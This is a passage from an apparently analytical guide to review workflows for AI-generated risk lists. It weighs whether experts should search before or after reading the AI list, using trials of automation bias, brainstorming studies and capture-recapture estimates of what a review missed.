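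Even a very large effect of this kind would reduce coverage only slightly. If the expert finds half the omissions without the list and none after reading it, coverage at m = 90% falls by five points instead of 3.6. The loss can exceed five points only if experts working without the list find more than half the omissions. With a model this good, an organiser deciding whether to pay for a separate human search should therefore ask mainly how much harm one missed consideration could do.

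## Choosing whether the human or the AI goes first

An organiser who decides to include a human search still has to choose when the expert sees the AI list. At least five orders are possible.

| Order | What the expert has seen before searching | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| List first | The material under review and the AI list | The expert judges the listed items and adds omissions |
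| Human first, then list | Only the material | The expert records the findings, then reads the AI list and revises |
| Parallel with a merge | Only the material | Someone else combines the expert's list with the AI list |
| Hints on request | Only the material | The expert asks the model for suggestions when stuck |
| Split panel | The AI list for some experts, only the material for the others | The organiser pools everyone's findings |

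A review is independent-first if the expert finishes their own search before reading the model's list, even if the model wrote the list earlier.

Most of the trials that varied the order come from medicine. They measured whether doctors reached the right answer, which is only partly relevant to finding omissions.

### Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially prompted version of GPT-4. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. One group read the model's suggestions before answering. The other group answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then consulted the model and could revise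 their answers.

Doctors scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when the AI went second and 85% when it went first. The model alone averaged 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval ran from about two points in favour of the AI going second to eight points in favour of it going first. The trial had enough doctors to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

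Scores on "actionable decisions", meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps, were 8.9 percentage points higher when the AI went first, with an interval from about one to 16. These decisions counted for four of the 19 points available per case, so the advantage was roughly a third of a point. This was one of several comparisons in a study that Everett and colleagues describe as exploratory.

This trial is probably the best evidence for showing experts the list first. But the model scored 87% and unaided doctors scored 75%, so any order that makes doctors agree with the model more will tend to raise their scores. Agreeing with an AI list can't help a reviewer add points that the list missed. The doctors' scores don't separate the points they found themselves from those they took from the model, so the trial can't show which order helped them find more of what the model missed.

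### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings each showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers alongside each X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs.

Radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI 89% of the time, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's answers at once. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 65% of the time and the second group 71%. The difference in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the difference for flagged findings passed only the looser threshold that the researchers had chosen.

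The table covers findings that radiologists seldom disagree about, so the correct answers are more trustworthy. It restates the paper's error rates in terms of the tasks a reviewer of an AI list has to do.

| | Saw the AI's answers at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a real finding that the AI had missed | 73% | 75% |
| Accepted a false finding that the AI had flagged | 41% | 36% |
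| Left out a real finding that the AI had flagged | 11% | 8% |

Recall on omissions, in the first row, hardly differs between the groups. With so few radiologists, the true difference could be about 16 points in either direction. A fall as large as the one roughly estimated in the code-review experiment, from 50% to 14%, would probably have shown up, but a fall of ten points might not have.

The form also made omissions unusually easy to find, because it named all 33 possible findings and the radiologists never had to think of a category that the AI had left out. Someone reviewing a list of risks has no such form. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether reviewers accept false items, where answering first seems to have helped a little, than about whether the AI's list narrows their search for missing ones.

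### One right answer or many

Doctors form their first ideas about a patient very quickly, and these ideas influence what they ask next. *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* cites a study in which family doctors (GPs) read a short description of a patient. Those who didn't mention cancer as a possibility at that stage were less likely to diagnose it at the end. If first ideas matter this much, showing doctors an AI's list early could help by adding to them.

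Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether it matters when doctors see a list of possible diagnoses, using 297 GPs and nine simulated patients. GPs who saw no list diagnosed 63% of cases correctly. Those who saw a list, with 17 diagnoses on average, before asking the patient any questions got 69% right. Those who gave a preliminary diagnosis and then saw the possibilities that their questions hadn't ruled out got 65% right. Only the early list was significantly better than no list.

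This is a weaker argument for list-first review than it looks, because the full list always contained the correct diagnosis. GPs therefore lost nothing if they didn't think of a diagnosis beyond the 17 suggested. To learn whether a list makes GPs overlook diagnoses it omits, researchers would have to remove the correct diagnosis from some of the lists and count how many GPs still reached it.

Even then, an order that improves diagnosis could be the worse choice for a review, which needs a broad search. A doctor who settles on the right disease has succeeded, however few alternatives they considered, so an order could help by directing their attention to a few strong candidates. A reviewer whose attention is narrowed in the same way might find one of 12 omissions and miss the other 11.

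Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, came closer to measuring breadth. They tested Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, with medical students and doctors in Canada. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN register, some used it after learning only the patient's main complaint and others after receiving all the information. Patient Safety Learning's summary (2021) reports that the program increased both the number of diagnoses people considered and their chance of being right, whether they used it early or late. That number presumably includes suggestions from Isabel, so it doesn't measure how widely people searched on their own.

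Idea generation is closer to a search for considerations because it has no single right answer. In *Timing Matters*, a 2025 experiment by Peinuan Qin and colleagues, 60 people came up with ideas for a writing task. Those who used a language model from the beginning had fewer original ideas than those who thought on their own first. This is only modest support for searching before reading the AI list, because the ideas, unlike risks, didn't have to be valid.

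### Keeping the expert's list away from the model

Who goes first affects the model as well as the expert. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was prompted to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated what the doctors had written.

In a random sample of 58 cases, the model's output contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the AI went second and 3% of those where it went first. The 3% is surprisingly low, because doctors who had just read the model's suggestions could have copied them. The comparison therefore needs support from a cleaner test.

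In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the cases from the same trial with and without the clinicians' answers. The model shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8% of runs without those answers and 79% with them. For the recommended next steps, the figure rose from 13% to 75%.

Lopez and colleagues also tested eight models, in 21 configurations, on 61 published hospital cases. Some models copied the clinician's list much more than others. When the list was designed to omit the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o included that diagnosis about 30 percentage points less often than when it worked alone. The average drop was 5.4 points, and Gemini 3 Pro showed almost none.

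Copying can greatly reduce a review's coverage. In the earlier example, the AI lists 28 valid considerations and an expert working alone finds 20, for a total of 34 without duplicates. Suppose the model sees the expert's list first, repeats all 20 points and still stops at 28 items. It then adds only eight new ones, so the finished review contains 28 considerations instead of 34. The model also appears to confirm all 20 of the expert's points independently, when it would have found only 14 of them by itself.

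Preventing this takes almost no effort. The organiser can have the model write its list in a fresh session and save it before giving the expert's findings to any model.

### Whether experts reject good AI items

An expert who searches first may become attached to their own list. If they work for three hours and then find 14 valid points in the AI list that they missed, they may defend their own list by dismissing some of those points as trivial or far-fetched. Rejecting enough valid points would cancel out what the review gained from the independent search.

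The radiologists who answered first seemed reluctant to change their minds. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of the ones on which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate overall. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it burdensome to reopen work they have just finished.

How much rejection would cancel the benefit depends on the model. Let d be the extra share of valid AI items that an expert rejects because they searched first. The benefit disappears when

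d = (1 − m) / m × (r when searching first − r when reading the list first).

If r takes the code-review estimates of 50% and 14%, then d is about 50% when the AI list contains 42% of the valid considerations, 15% when it contains 70%, and 4% when it contains 90%. An expert working with an excellent model could therefore undo the benefit of going first by wrongly striking out a few more items than they otherwise would have.

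There isn't much evidence that experts reject good items at a higher rate after searching first. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who searched first left out 8% of the findings that the AI had correctly flagged, compared with 11% for those who saw the AI's answers at once. In Everett and colleagues' trial, consulting the AI second raised the score for actionable decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* reports that people who worked out a case and then consulted Isabel added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 cases and dropped none, although they did drop some important tests.

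Accepting an AI item should also be easier in a list review than in a diagnosis. A radiologist who changes "absent" to "present" admits a mistake, and a doctor limited to three diagnoses has to remove one to add another. A reviewer can accept the AI's point that a supplier might go bankrupt and keep everything on their own list. They may still be embarrassed to have missed it, so the objection still partly applies.

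The way an organiser asks for revisions may matter too. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, had 96 doctors give a diagnosis before seeing advice from GPT-5.2. The groups differed only in what they read about who was responsible for the result. Final accuracy was 59% in the control group, 72% in a group whose responsibility prompts focused on disagreements with the AI, and 50% in a group told that they and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Each group had only 24 doctors, and the fall from 59% to 50% could be due to chance. But every doctor gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so order alone doesn't determine how well people use an AI's advice.

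Overconfidence could be a problem even when experts accept every good item. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) describes three experiments with family doctors. The experiments found no clear and consistent effect of a list of suggestions on how doctors reasoned, but doctors who were confident in their first diagnosis searched less and changed their minds less often. The researchers suspect that seeing one's own diagnosis on the list can increase that confidence. A reviewer who finds 14 of their 20 points on the AI list might conclude that little is missing, but agreement on common points is weak evidence that they and the AI haven't both overlooked rare ones.

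### A warning instead of a different order

An organiser might hope to keep the convenience of having reviewers read the list first, and to prevent the harm with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a sophisticated version of this approach. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the recommendations contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

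Doctors in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgement of three models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial varied the warning, not the order, so it can't show whether the warning works better than answering first. It is good evidence that a specific warning can help people catch errors in a model's writing. Omissions are harder to warn about, because a traffic light beside each item on an AI list can't mark a missing item. A rating for the whole list could indicate that it looks incomplete, but the models that produce the rating may miss the same points. The reviewer would still have to think of the missing points after reading the list.

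### Time and what reviewers prefer

Having the human go first added little time in these trials. Everett's doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI came first and 688 when it came second, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the average with the AI second rose to 723 seconds, and the 15% difference became statistically significant. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders.

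Those radiologists often spent very little time on the AI's answers after giving their own, so some of the time saved may have come from barely considering its advice. Both tasks were also short, and an expert who spends three hours searching a project file before opening the AI list will notice the extra time much more.

Reviewers tend to like seeing the AI's work early. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start found them useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who gave their own answers first. Those who answered first also rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work. But in Everett and colleagues' trial, almost everyone enjoyed using the system in either order, perhaps because it compared the doctor's reasoning with its own instead of only giving a verdict.

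*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two sets of code changes, one with an AI assistant that gave them a summary and possible problems at the start, and one with an assistant that answered only when asked. Most preferred getting the AI's input at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. But when they knew the code well or wanted full control, some preferred to ask for help themselves.

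One participant worried about being "a bit colored" by the early suggestions and missing something else. This person suggested a compromise where the AI would first summarise what the code did, the reviewer would look for problems, and the AI would then suggest any the reviewer had missed. A neutral summary could give reviewers of long project files much of the orientation they like without naming any risks, though what it includes might still steer them.

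Another participant guessed that a team that now misses ten problems might miss only two with the tool. The experiment didn't count the problems people found, so it can't test either prediction. Preference still matters, because a reviewer who dislikes the procedure may rush the independent search or open the AI list early.

### Matching the order to the review

Experts are most likely to take the AI's items seriously if they read the list first, and the list gives newcomers a quick introduction to the subject. This order suits routine reviews in which a missed consideration would do little harm, and reviewers who know too little to get far alone. The main drawback is that the expert can't afterwards search for considerations without being influenced by the list, whereas an expert who searches first can still read it later.

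When one expert has to do the whole review and an omission could be serious, it is safer for the expert to list considerations before seeing the AI's list. The expert can then draw on what they know about the site or the field before the AI's list influences them, but they will spend time on points that list already contains. This order suits a senior engineer who knows a plant's maintenance history much better than it suits a generalist, who would spend most of the search rediscovering obvious risks.

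A parallel review protects the expert's search as well as having the expert go first, and the expert can't reject AI items they never see. It also finishes sooner, because both lists are made at the same time. But someone has to merge the lists and judge the AI's items. If they are careless, they could mistake a specific risk, such as the former contractor's working login, for a duplicate of a broader item and drop it. A parallel review suits organisations that can pay for a second knowledgeable person, particularly when the first is likely to defend their own work.

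If the AI gives hints only on request, experts can follow their own line of thought until they ask for help. Teams in the AI impact workshops worked this way, turning to the AI only after they had ideas of their own. But people may not ask. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial in which junior doctors sought and read Isabel's advice only about 2% of the time. Any valid AI item that nobody asks for stays out of the review unless the organiser adds the full list at the end.

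The model also has to see the expert's notes to give hints that fill gaps in them, which brings back the risk that it will copy them. Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model the clinician was uncertain restored accuracy it had lost because of a misleading list. A similar instruction might make hints more independent. Hints seem best for live workshops and for experts who want to stay in control, with a separate AI list saved beforehand.

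An organiser with several experts can have some search for considerations before reading the AI list and others read the list first. Suppose the list has 12 omissions, and an expert who searches first finds half of them while one who reads the list first finds a sixth. The table shows how many a panel of four would find if the experts' misses were unrelated.

| Panel of four experts | Omissions found by at least one expert | Expected number, out of 12 |
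|---|---|---|
| All read the list first | 52% | 6 |
| Two read it first, two search first | 83% | 10 |
| All search first | 94% | 11 |

On these invented figures, the split panel finds about one fewer omission than a panel in which everyone searches first, and only two experts spend time rediscovering the AI's points. The other two can judge the AI list without a list of their own to defend. Real panels would find fewer omissions, because some are hard for anyone to spot and the two who read the list may miss the same points. With only two experts, the organiser would have to give up one of these advantages or rely on one person's search to find what the AI missed.

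## Running a review that starts with independent human search

A review that starts with independent human search has eight steps. Before the first one, the model writes its list without seeing any expert's notes, and the organiser saves the list where the experts can't open it.

1. Write a neutral brief.
2. Have each expert search alone, for a fixed time, before any discussion.
3. Ask for a second pass once the first seems exhausted.
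4. Save each expert's list so that nobody can change it.
5. Show the experts the AI list.
6. Have them judge its items, if possible without knowing which ones the model wrote.
7. Ask everyone to search again for considerations that no list contains.
8. Merge duplicates and record who found what.

The second and third steps have much better evidence than the others, which rely more on common sense. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on brainstorming and personal decisions that long predate AI-generated lists.

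### Writing a neutral brief

The brief should specify what experts are reviewing, what decision the review will inform, which documents and tools they may use, and what counts as one consideration. It shouldn't include sample answers or headings from last year's review.

If the model drafts the brief, experts can pick up its view of the problem before they open the AI list. Suppose a hospital is introducing a new booking system, and the experts are asked, in the model's wording, to list "risks to privacy, accessibility and uptime". An expert who follows that brief may never consider how receptionists will cope. A question such as "What could go wrong, and for whom, if the hospital switches to this system in March?" leaves room for that concern. Experts should also get the original project file instead of a model's summary, which may omit the same details as the AI list.

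Even a few examples may narrow a search. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked MBA students to list what mattered to them when choosing a business school. Some started with a blank page, while others saw four examples, three of them about reputation or ranking. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of 28 and marked the ones they had already written down. Those who had seen examples missed 10.8 relevant objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for the others.

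The difference may partly reflect how the students matched the two lists. A student who didn't count a printed example as their own would have marked it as missed, which could explain up to about two of the three extra misses. But leaving examples out of the brief has no downside, so even modest evidence is enough reason to do it.

### Searching alone before any discussion

In 1957, Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming with the claim that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as they do alone. Researchers test this by comparing real groups with nominal groups, whose members work separately. The researchers then pool the nominal group's ideas and count duplicates once.

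*Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments comparing groups that brainstormed together with nominal groups, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four found no difference, but all four used groups of two, so an organiser with only two experts has less reason to worry about letting them talk.

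Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own to find out why real groups do worse. The main cause was production blocking, where people have to wait while someone else speaks. Meanwhile, they may forget an idea or decide it is no longer relevant. In a meeting about the hospital's system, a lawyer who has just thought of a problem with patient consent could forget it while listening to an engineer talk about passwords.

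Experts can still meet after searching alone. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, compared teams that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups that started alone produced about three times as many ideas per unit of time, and their ideas were better on average. The result for the best ideas is less certain, because MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* reports the opposite finding from the same researchers, apparently based on an earlier draft. The number of ideas is more relevant here, since a reviewer needs many valid points more than one brilliant one. However, none of these experiments checked whether ideas were valid in the way a risk has to be.

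Reviewers who search independently can still miss important considerations. In *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), 62 MBA students listed their objectives in choosing a business school in a session of about 15 minutes. On average, they wrote down 6.0 of the 13.6 objectives that they later ticked as relevant on a master list, and 71% missed at least one of their own top five.

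Much more time to think made little difference. Another 28 students had a week to consider what they wanted from a summer internship, and were reminded halfway through and encouraged to consult other people. They listed 6.8 of 14.8 relevant objectives, or 46%, compared with 44% in the short session. This is only a rough comparison because the two decisions were different.

The objectives that the internship students had missed seem to have mattered to them. The students rated these at 6.8 out of 9 for importance, close to the 7.4 they gave to those they had listed. They rated a made-up objective at only 2.9, which suggests they were not ticking items on the printed list just because the items sounded sensible.

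An organiser should probably set a fixed time for the search, such as two hours for the first pass and one for the second, instead of leaving it open for a week.

### Asking for a second pass

How an organiser asks reviewers for more considerations matters a great deal. Bond and colleagues (2010) had 295 MBA students list their objectives for an internship. The students gave 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six requests to add more.

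| Request | Objectives added (mean) | Students who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four categories | 3.56 | 81% |

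The warning was that people usually list less than half of their important objectives at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with little extra effort. Without it, four students in five added nothing. An organiser who asks an expert "Anything to add?" is making much the same request as the first one in the table, so a "no" doesn't show that the list is complete.

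The table probably overstates the gains, because it counts everything the students wrote. In another of the experiments, 20 doctoral students added an average of 4.5 objectives in a second pass, but these covered only 2.9 more objectives on the master list. Some of the additions may have been repeats in different words.

Bond and colleagues suggest asking people to roughly double their first list. That seems too much for an expert who has already found 20 risks. Students know what matters to them, but an expert who has to find 20 more risks may start inventing them. Asking for five or ten more is probably safer, and experts can mark the ones they doubt so that someone checks them later.

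### Whether category prompts widen the search

Categories could help people who search too narrowly. Bond and colleagues asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said they had focused on too few aspects, and just over a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

The researchers also sorted the objectives from their first business-school study into four categories. Students had listed 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst, compared with 1.8 and 1.4 if their objectives had been evenly spread. Some of this unevenness would have appeared even if the gaps were random, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives the student had listed in them.

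Categories helped less than expected. Students who had them from the start listed 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who started with a blank page, but missed just as many relevant ones (7.9). They seem to have written more specific objectives without covering a wider range. In the second pass, students with categories added slightly more than those who got only the warning, but the difference could be due to chance.

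Categories can also do harm when they are incomplete. In the memory experiments, people who saw the names of some categories recalled fewer words from the others. The business-school experiment couldn't have shown this problem because its categories ("professional benefits", "professional costs", "personal benefits", "personal costs" and "other") covered almost everything. A set such as "technical, legal and financial" leaves out a lot, so it could cause the problem.

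Category prompts are therefore best kept for the second pass, after experts have written down the considerations they thought of unaided. Prompts that name stages of the project or groups of people are safer than prompts that name kinds of risk, and no prompt should copy the AI list's headings. Different experts can also get different prompts, so that they don't all miss the same things.

Some prompts may help by raising subjects that people avoid. Lee and colleagues tried an early version of their privacy tool with 11 practitioners. It led them through a product's intended and unintended uses, then the people affected, and then the harms. One participant disliked assuming that users would do something bad, and someone like that might not consider misuse without a prompt. But the trial had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many risks the prompts added.

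Govers and colleagues used empathy mapping, in which a team considers what a particular person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. They asked teams to pick one person they could relate to and one they couldn't. For the hospital's booking system, these might be a receptionist facing a long queue and a patient who doesn't own a phone. These prompts don't name a risk, so they leave the expert more to discover than a heading such as "accessibility" does.

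### Saving the human lists and opening the AI list

Each expert should hand in a dated list before talking to the others or seeing the AI list. The organiser keeps that version unchanged, and the expert can keep working on a copy. The saved version should include doubtful points and mark which entries came from the second pass. Someone who has just read a good idea can easily believe they would have thought of it anyway, and the saved list shows whether they had listed it beforehand.

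Once all the experts have submitted their lists, they should see the model's list, however thorough their own are. In the 2010 experiments, even after the most successful prompts, people still recognised many relevant objectives on the master list that they had missed. An AI list can serve the same purpose, but it contains false items, so experts can't just tick whatever looks familiar.

### Hiding who wrote each item

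Experts may accept an item too readily because a model wrote it, or dismiss it for the same reason. They may also hesitate to reject an item from the head of their department. To avoid both problems, someone who isn't judging can put all the items in the same format, shuffle them and remove the names. The reformatting has to preserve the details of each item.

Hiding each item's source works best with several experts, since an unfamiliar item could then have come from a colleague. An expert working alone will know that every unfamiliar item came from the model. If the organiser can't find a second person to judge the list, the expert can at least write down a reason for each rejection.

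Knowing an item's source can help experts assess it. For example, items from a model that often invents references need closer checking. Experts can first judge each item without knowing its source, then see the source and explain any change of mind in writing. If two experts disagree about an item, it should stay in the review with a note recording the disagreement.

### The last search and the merge

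By the seventh step, everyone has read the AI list, so this search has the weaknesses of a list-first review. But the list can no longer affect the independent findings, and experts can now answer questions that they couldn't have answered earlier. They can look for one event that would cause several of the listed problems at once, as the fire at Browns Ferry did, or for a group of people that no item mentions.

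Production blocking is still a problem here, so the experts should write alone for ten minutes and then take turns reading out one new point each. Bond and colleagues recommend taking turns and expect the discussion to produce objectives that nobody had listed. The discussion can be short, because Girotra and colleagues found that ideas that built on earlier ones were no better than other ideas.

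Merging the lists can cause arguments about what counts as one consideration. In Bond and colleagues' 2008 studies, students decided which of their own objectives matched those on the master list, and some matched them very loosely. One student matched "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" with "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers". The researchers think such matches made the students' lists look more complete than they were.

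A simple rule is to merge two items only if dealing with one would also deal with the other. Closing a former contractor's login does nothing about unencrypted backups, so the two stay separate even if the AI list calls both "data protection risks". The rule belongs in the brief, because experts may find it harder to agree once they know which items are theirs. If they still can't agree, keeping both items and linking them is safer.

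A model can suggest likely duplicates for a person to approve. This fits with what Govers and colleagues advise, which is to use AI mostly for the tedious parts of brainstorming and leave the ideas to the team. The final record should show everyone who found each consideration and at which step, because estimates of what the whole panel missed depend on this information.

### Signs that a search wasn't independent

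An expert may use a chatbot during the search, perhaps without thinking of it as cheating. The expert's list then looks like independent support for the AI list, even though much of it came from a similar source. Using a different chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because models tend to leave out the same things.

A large overlap with the AI list is one sign that an expert used a model. An expert with 19 of 20 points on the AI list would stand out if the other experts had about 14, but may just have thought of common points that the model also listed. Shared mistakes are better evidence. An expert who repeats two of the model's unusual false items in similar words has probably used a model. A list with nothing specific to the site is also suspicious if the expert knows the site well.

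The brief should say which tools are allowed and that AI summaries in search engines count as AI. It also helps to explain that the organiser already has a model's list, so copying from a chatbot adds nothing. For an important review, the experts can search in a supervised room with the project file and no internet connection. If an expert turns out to have used a chatbot, their valid points can stay in the review, but the organiser should treat that expert as having read the list first.

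Experts may also make only a token effort because they know the AI list is coming. Diehl and Stroebe describe a 1982 experiment by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty in which people thought of uses for an object. Those who believed that each member of their group had a different object produced more ideas than those who believed they all had the same one. People evidently work less when others could do the job for them, and an expert could easily think that a model could do theirs. Typical signs of low effort are a short list of broad headings, an early finish and a second pass that adds nothing.

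In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, teenagers produced more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them personally instead of as a group. Organisers can therefore keep experts' names on their saved lists and tell the experts that someone will count the valid points missing from the AI list. They can also give each expert a separate area for the second pass. But in another of the experiments, anxiety about evaluation reduced the number of ideas people produced alone, so experts should get credit for valid points without having to defend every rejected one in public.

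Some experts will have seen the AI list before the review begins, perhaps because a colleague emailed it to them. The organiser should ask about this before assigning roles. These experts can still judge the list's items, and someone else can do the independent search.

### Four experts and 25 hours

Suppose an organiser has four experts and an AI list of 34 items, 28 valid and six false. The list omits another 12 valid considerations. In the full design, all four experts search for three hours before reading the list. In the split design, two experts do this, while the other two start by judging the list's items and then search for an hour. Everyone joins the last search for half an hour.

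In the study where scientists rated criticisms of *Nature* papers, each criticism took them nearly ten minutes. At that pace, having two experts judge each of the 34 items would take about 11 hours of expert time in either design.

A case in Bond and colleagues' 2008 paper suggests how much each extra expert might add. Ralph Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of Seagate Software, a new company. Together they named 39 objectives, but each named only 14 (36%) on average. The paper's record of who named each objective implies that two executives picked at random would cover 58% of the 39, three would cover 72%, and four would cover 80%.

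The table applies these shares to the 12 omissions. It assumes that an expert who starts from the list finds 12% of the omissions, a third of the share that the others find. It also assumes that which omissions this expert finds is unrelated to which ones everyone else finds. It leaves out anything the panel finds in the last half hour.

| | All four search first | Two search first, two start from the list |
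|---|---|---|
| Hours searching before reading the AI list | 12 | 6 |
| Hours judging the AI list | 11 | 11 |
| Hours searching after reading it | 2 | 4 |
| Total expert hours | 25 | 21 |
| Omissions found, out of 12 | 9.7 | 8.1 |
| Coverage | 94% | 90% |

If all the experts search independently, they find between one and two more omissions than the split panel and take four more hours. The 12% is a guess, but the split panel would still find seven omissions even if the two experts who start from the list found none. Both columns are probably optimistic, because the 39 objectives include only what the 12 executives thought of, and points that a model misses may also be harder for people to find.

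If a fifth expert is available, the organiser could also use the four saved hours to add one who searches first. This larger split panel would take 24.5 hours and find 9.4 omissions, almost as many as four experts who all search first would find for the same money.

The split design is enough when the model usually covers the field well and a missed consideration would do limited harm. If the AI list contained 90% of the 40 valid considerations, full independence would find only about 0.5 more omissions on average than the split design. If the list contained 44%, full independence would find about three more, so it is worth the extra hours when the model is weak or nobody has tested it in the field. The split design also suits a panel in which two people have already seen the list.

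In a split panel, the experts whose knowledge nobody else shares should search before seeing the AI's list. If the hospital's panel includes two software engineers, a receptionist and a nurse, the receptionist and nurse should search first. The engineers can start from the list, because one may notice what the other overlooks.

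## Measuring what was missed and whether the list narrowed the search

The saved lists from an independent search let an organiser estimate how many considerations the experts and the model all missed. They don't show whether reading the AI list first would have narrowed anyone's search. To find that out, the organiser has to hide some valid items from reviewers and count how many they find anyway.

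### Estimating the total from the overlap

Ecologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake with a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

The AI list can serve as the first catch and an expert's list as the second. Let n₁ be the number of valid considerations on the AI list, n₂ the number the expert found before seeing it, m₁₂ the number on both lists, and N the unknown total. If the expert is as likely to find a point the model omitted as one it listed, the share of the AI list that the expert found equals the share of all considerations that the expert found:

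m₁₂ / n₁ ≈ n₂ / N, which gives N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m₁₂.

In the running example, the AI list has 28 valid items, the expert finds 20 considerations, and 14 are on both lists. The estimated total is 28 × 20 / 14 = 40. The merged list contains 34, so about six are still missing.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table with one unknown cell.

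| | Expert found it | Expert missed it |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI list | 14 | 14 |
| Not on the AI list | 6 | unknown |

The expert found half of the items on the list. If they also found half of the items the list omitted, they found six of those and missed six.

The same numbers give an estimate of m, the share of valid considerations that appear on the AI list. The list contains 14 of the expert's 20 points, so the estimate is 70%.

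The formula fails if the lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero, and it is unreliable for short lists. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m₁₂ + 1) − 1.

For the example, this gives 29 × 21 / 15 − 1 = 39.6. The corrected estimate is still imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of about 35 to 58. Since the merged list contains 34 considerations, anywhere from one to more than 20 could still be missing.

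### Why a list-first review always looks complete

Suppose the reviewer reads the AI list first, endorses all 28 valid items and adds two. The reviewer's list then has 30 items and shares 28 with the model's. The formula gives 28 × 30 / 28 = 30, which is the number on the merged list, so the estimated number of missing considerations is zero when the true number is ten.

This happens however short the AI list is. If the reviewer keeps every listed item, m₁₂ equals n₁, the two cancel, and the estimate is the length of the reviewer's list. Chapman's correction also gives 30. Rejecting a few items barely changes the estimate. If the reviewer strikes out two valid ones, it is 28 × 28 / 26, or 30.2.

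Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, describe the same problem in public health. Researchers estimate how many people in England use opiates or crack cocaine by comparing the names on lists from drug treatment, arrests and probation. But the criminal justice system refers some of the people on its lists to treatment, which puts them on the treatment list too. Jones and colleagues call these people "precaptured". They compare this to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch. Items that a reviewer has taken from the AI list are also precaptured, so their presence on both lists is no evidence of how many considerations exist.

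More data doesn't correct the error from wrongly assuming that lists are independent. Jones and colleagues simulated 200,000 people with referrals between lists, and a model that assumed independence estimated 154,400, with a 95% interval only about 1,400 people wide. With the real English data, four statistical models fitted the counts perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. A researcher has to know how people got onto each list to choose between these models.

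In a review, this information comes from the dated lists that experts hand in before seeing the AI list. A model that has copied an expert's notes inflates the overlap between the lists, just as a reviewer who has read the AI list does.

### When people and models find the same easy points

The estimate can still be too low when the expert searches before seeing the AI list, because the expert and the model both find the obvious points. Suppose the expert again finds 20 considerations, but 17 of them are on the AI list. The formula now gives 28 × 20 / 17, or about 33. The merged list contains 31, so about two seem to be missing when nine are.

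| How the expert worked | Expert's list | Shared with the AI list | Merged list | Estimated total | Seem to be missing | Really missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
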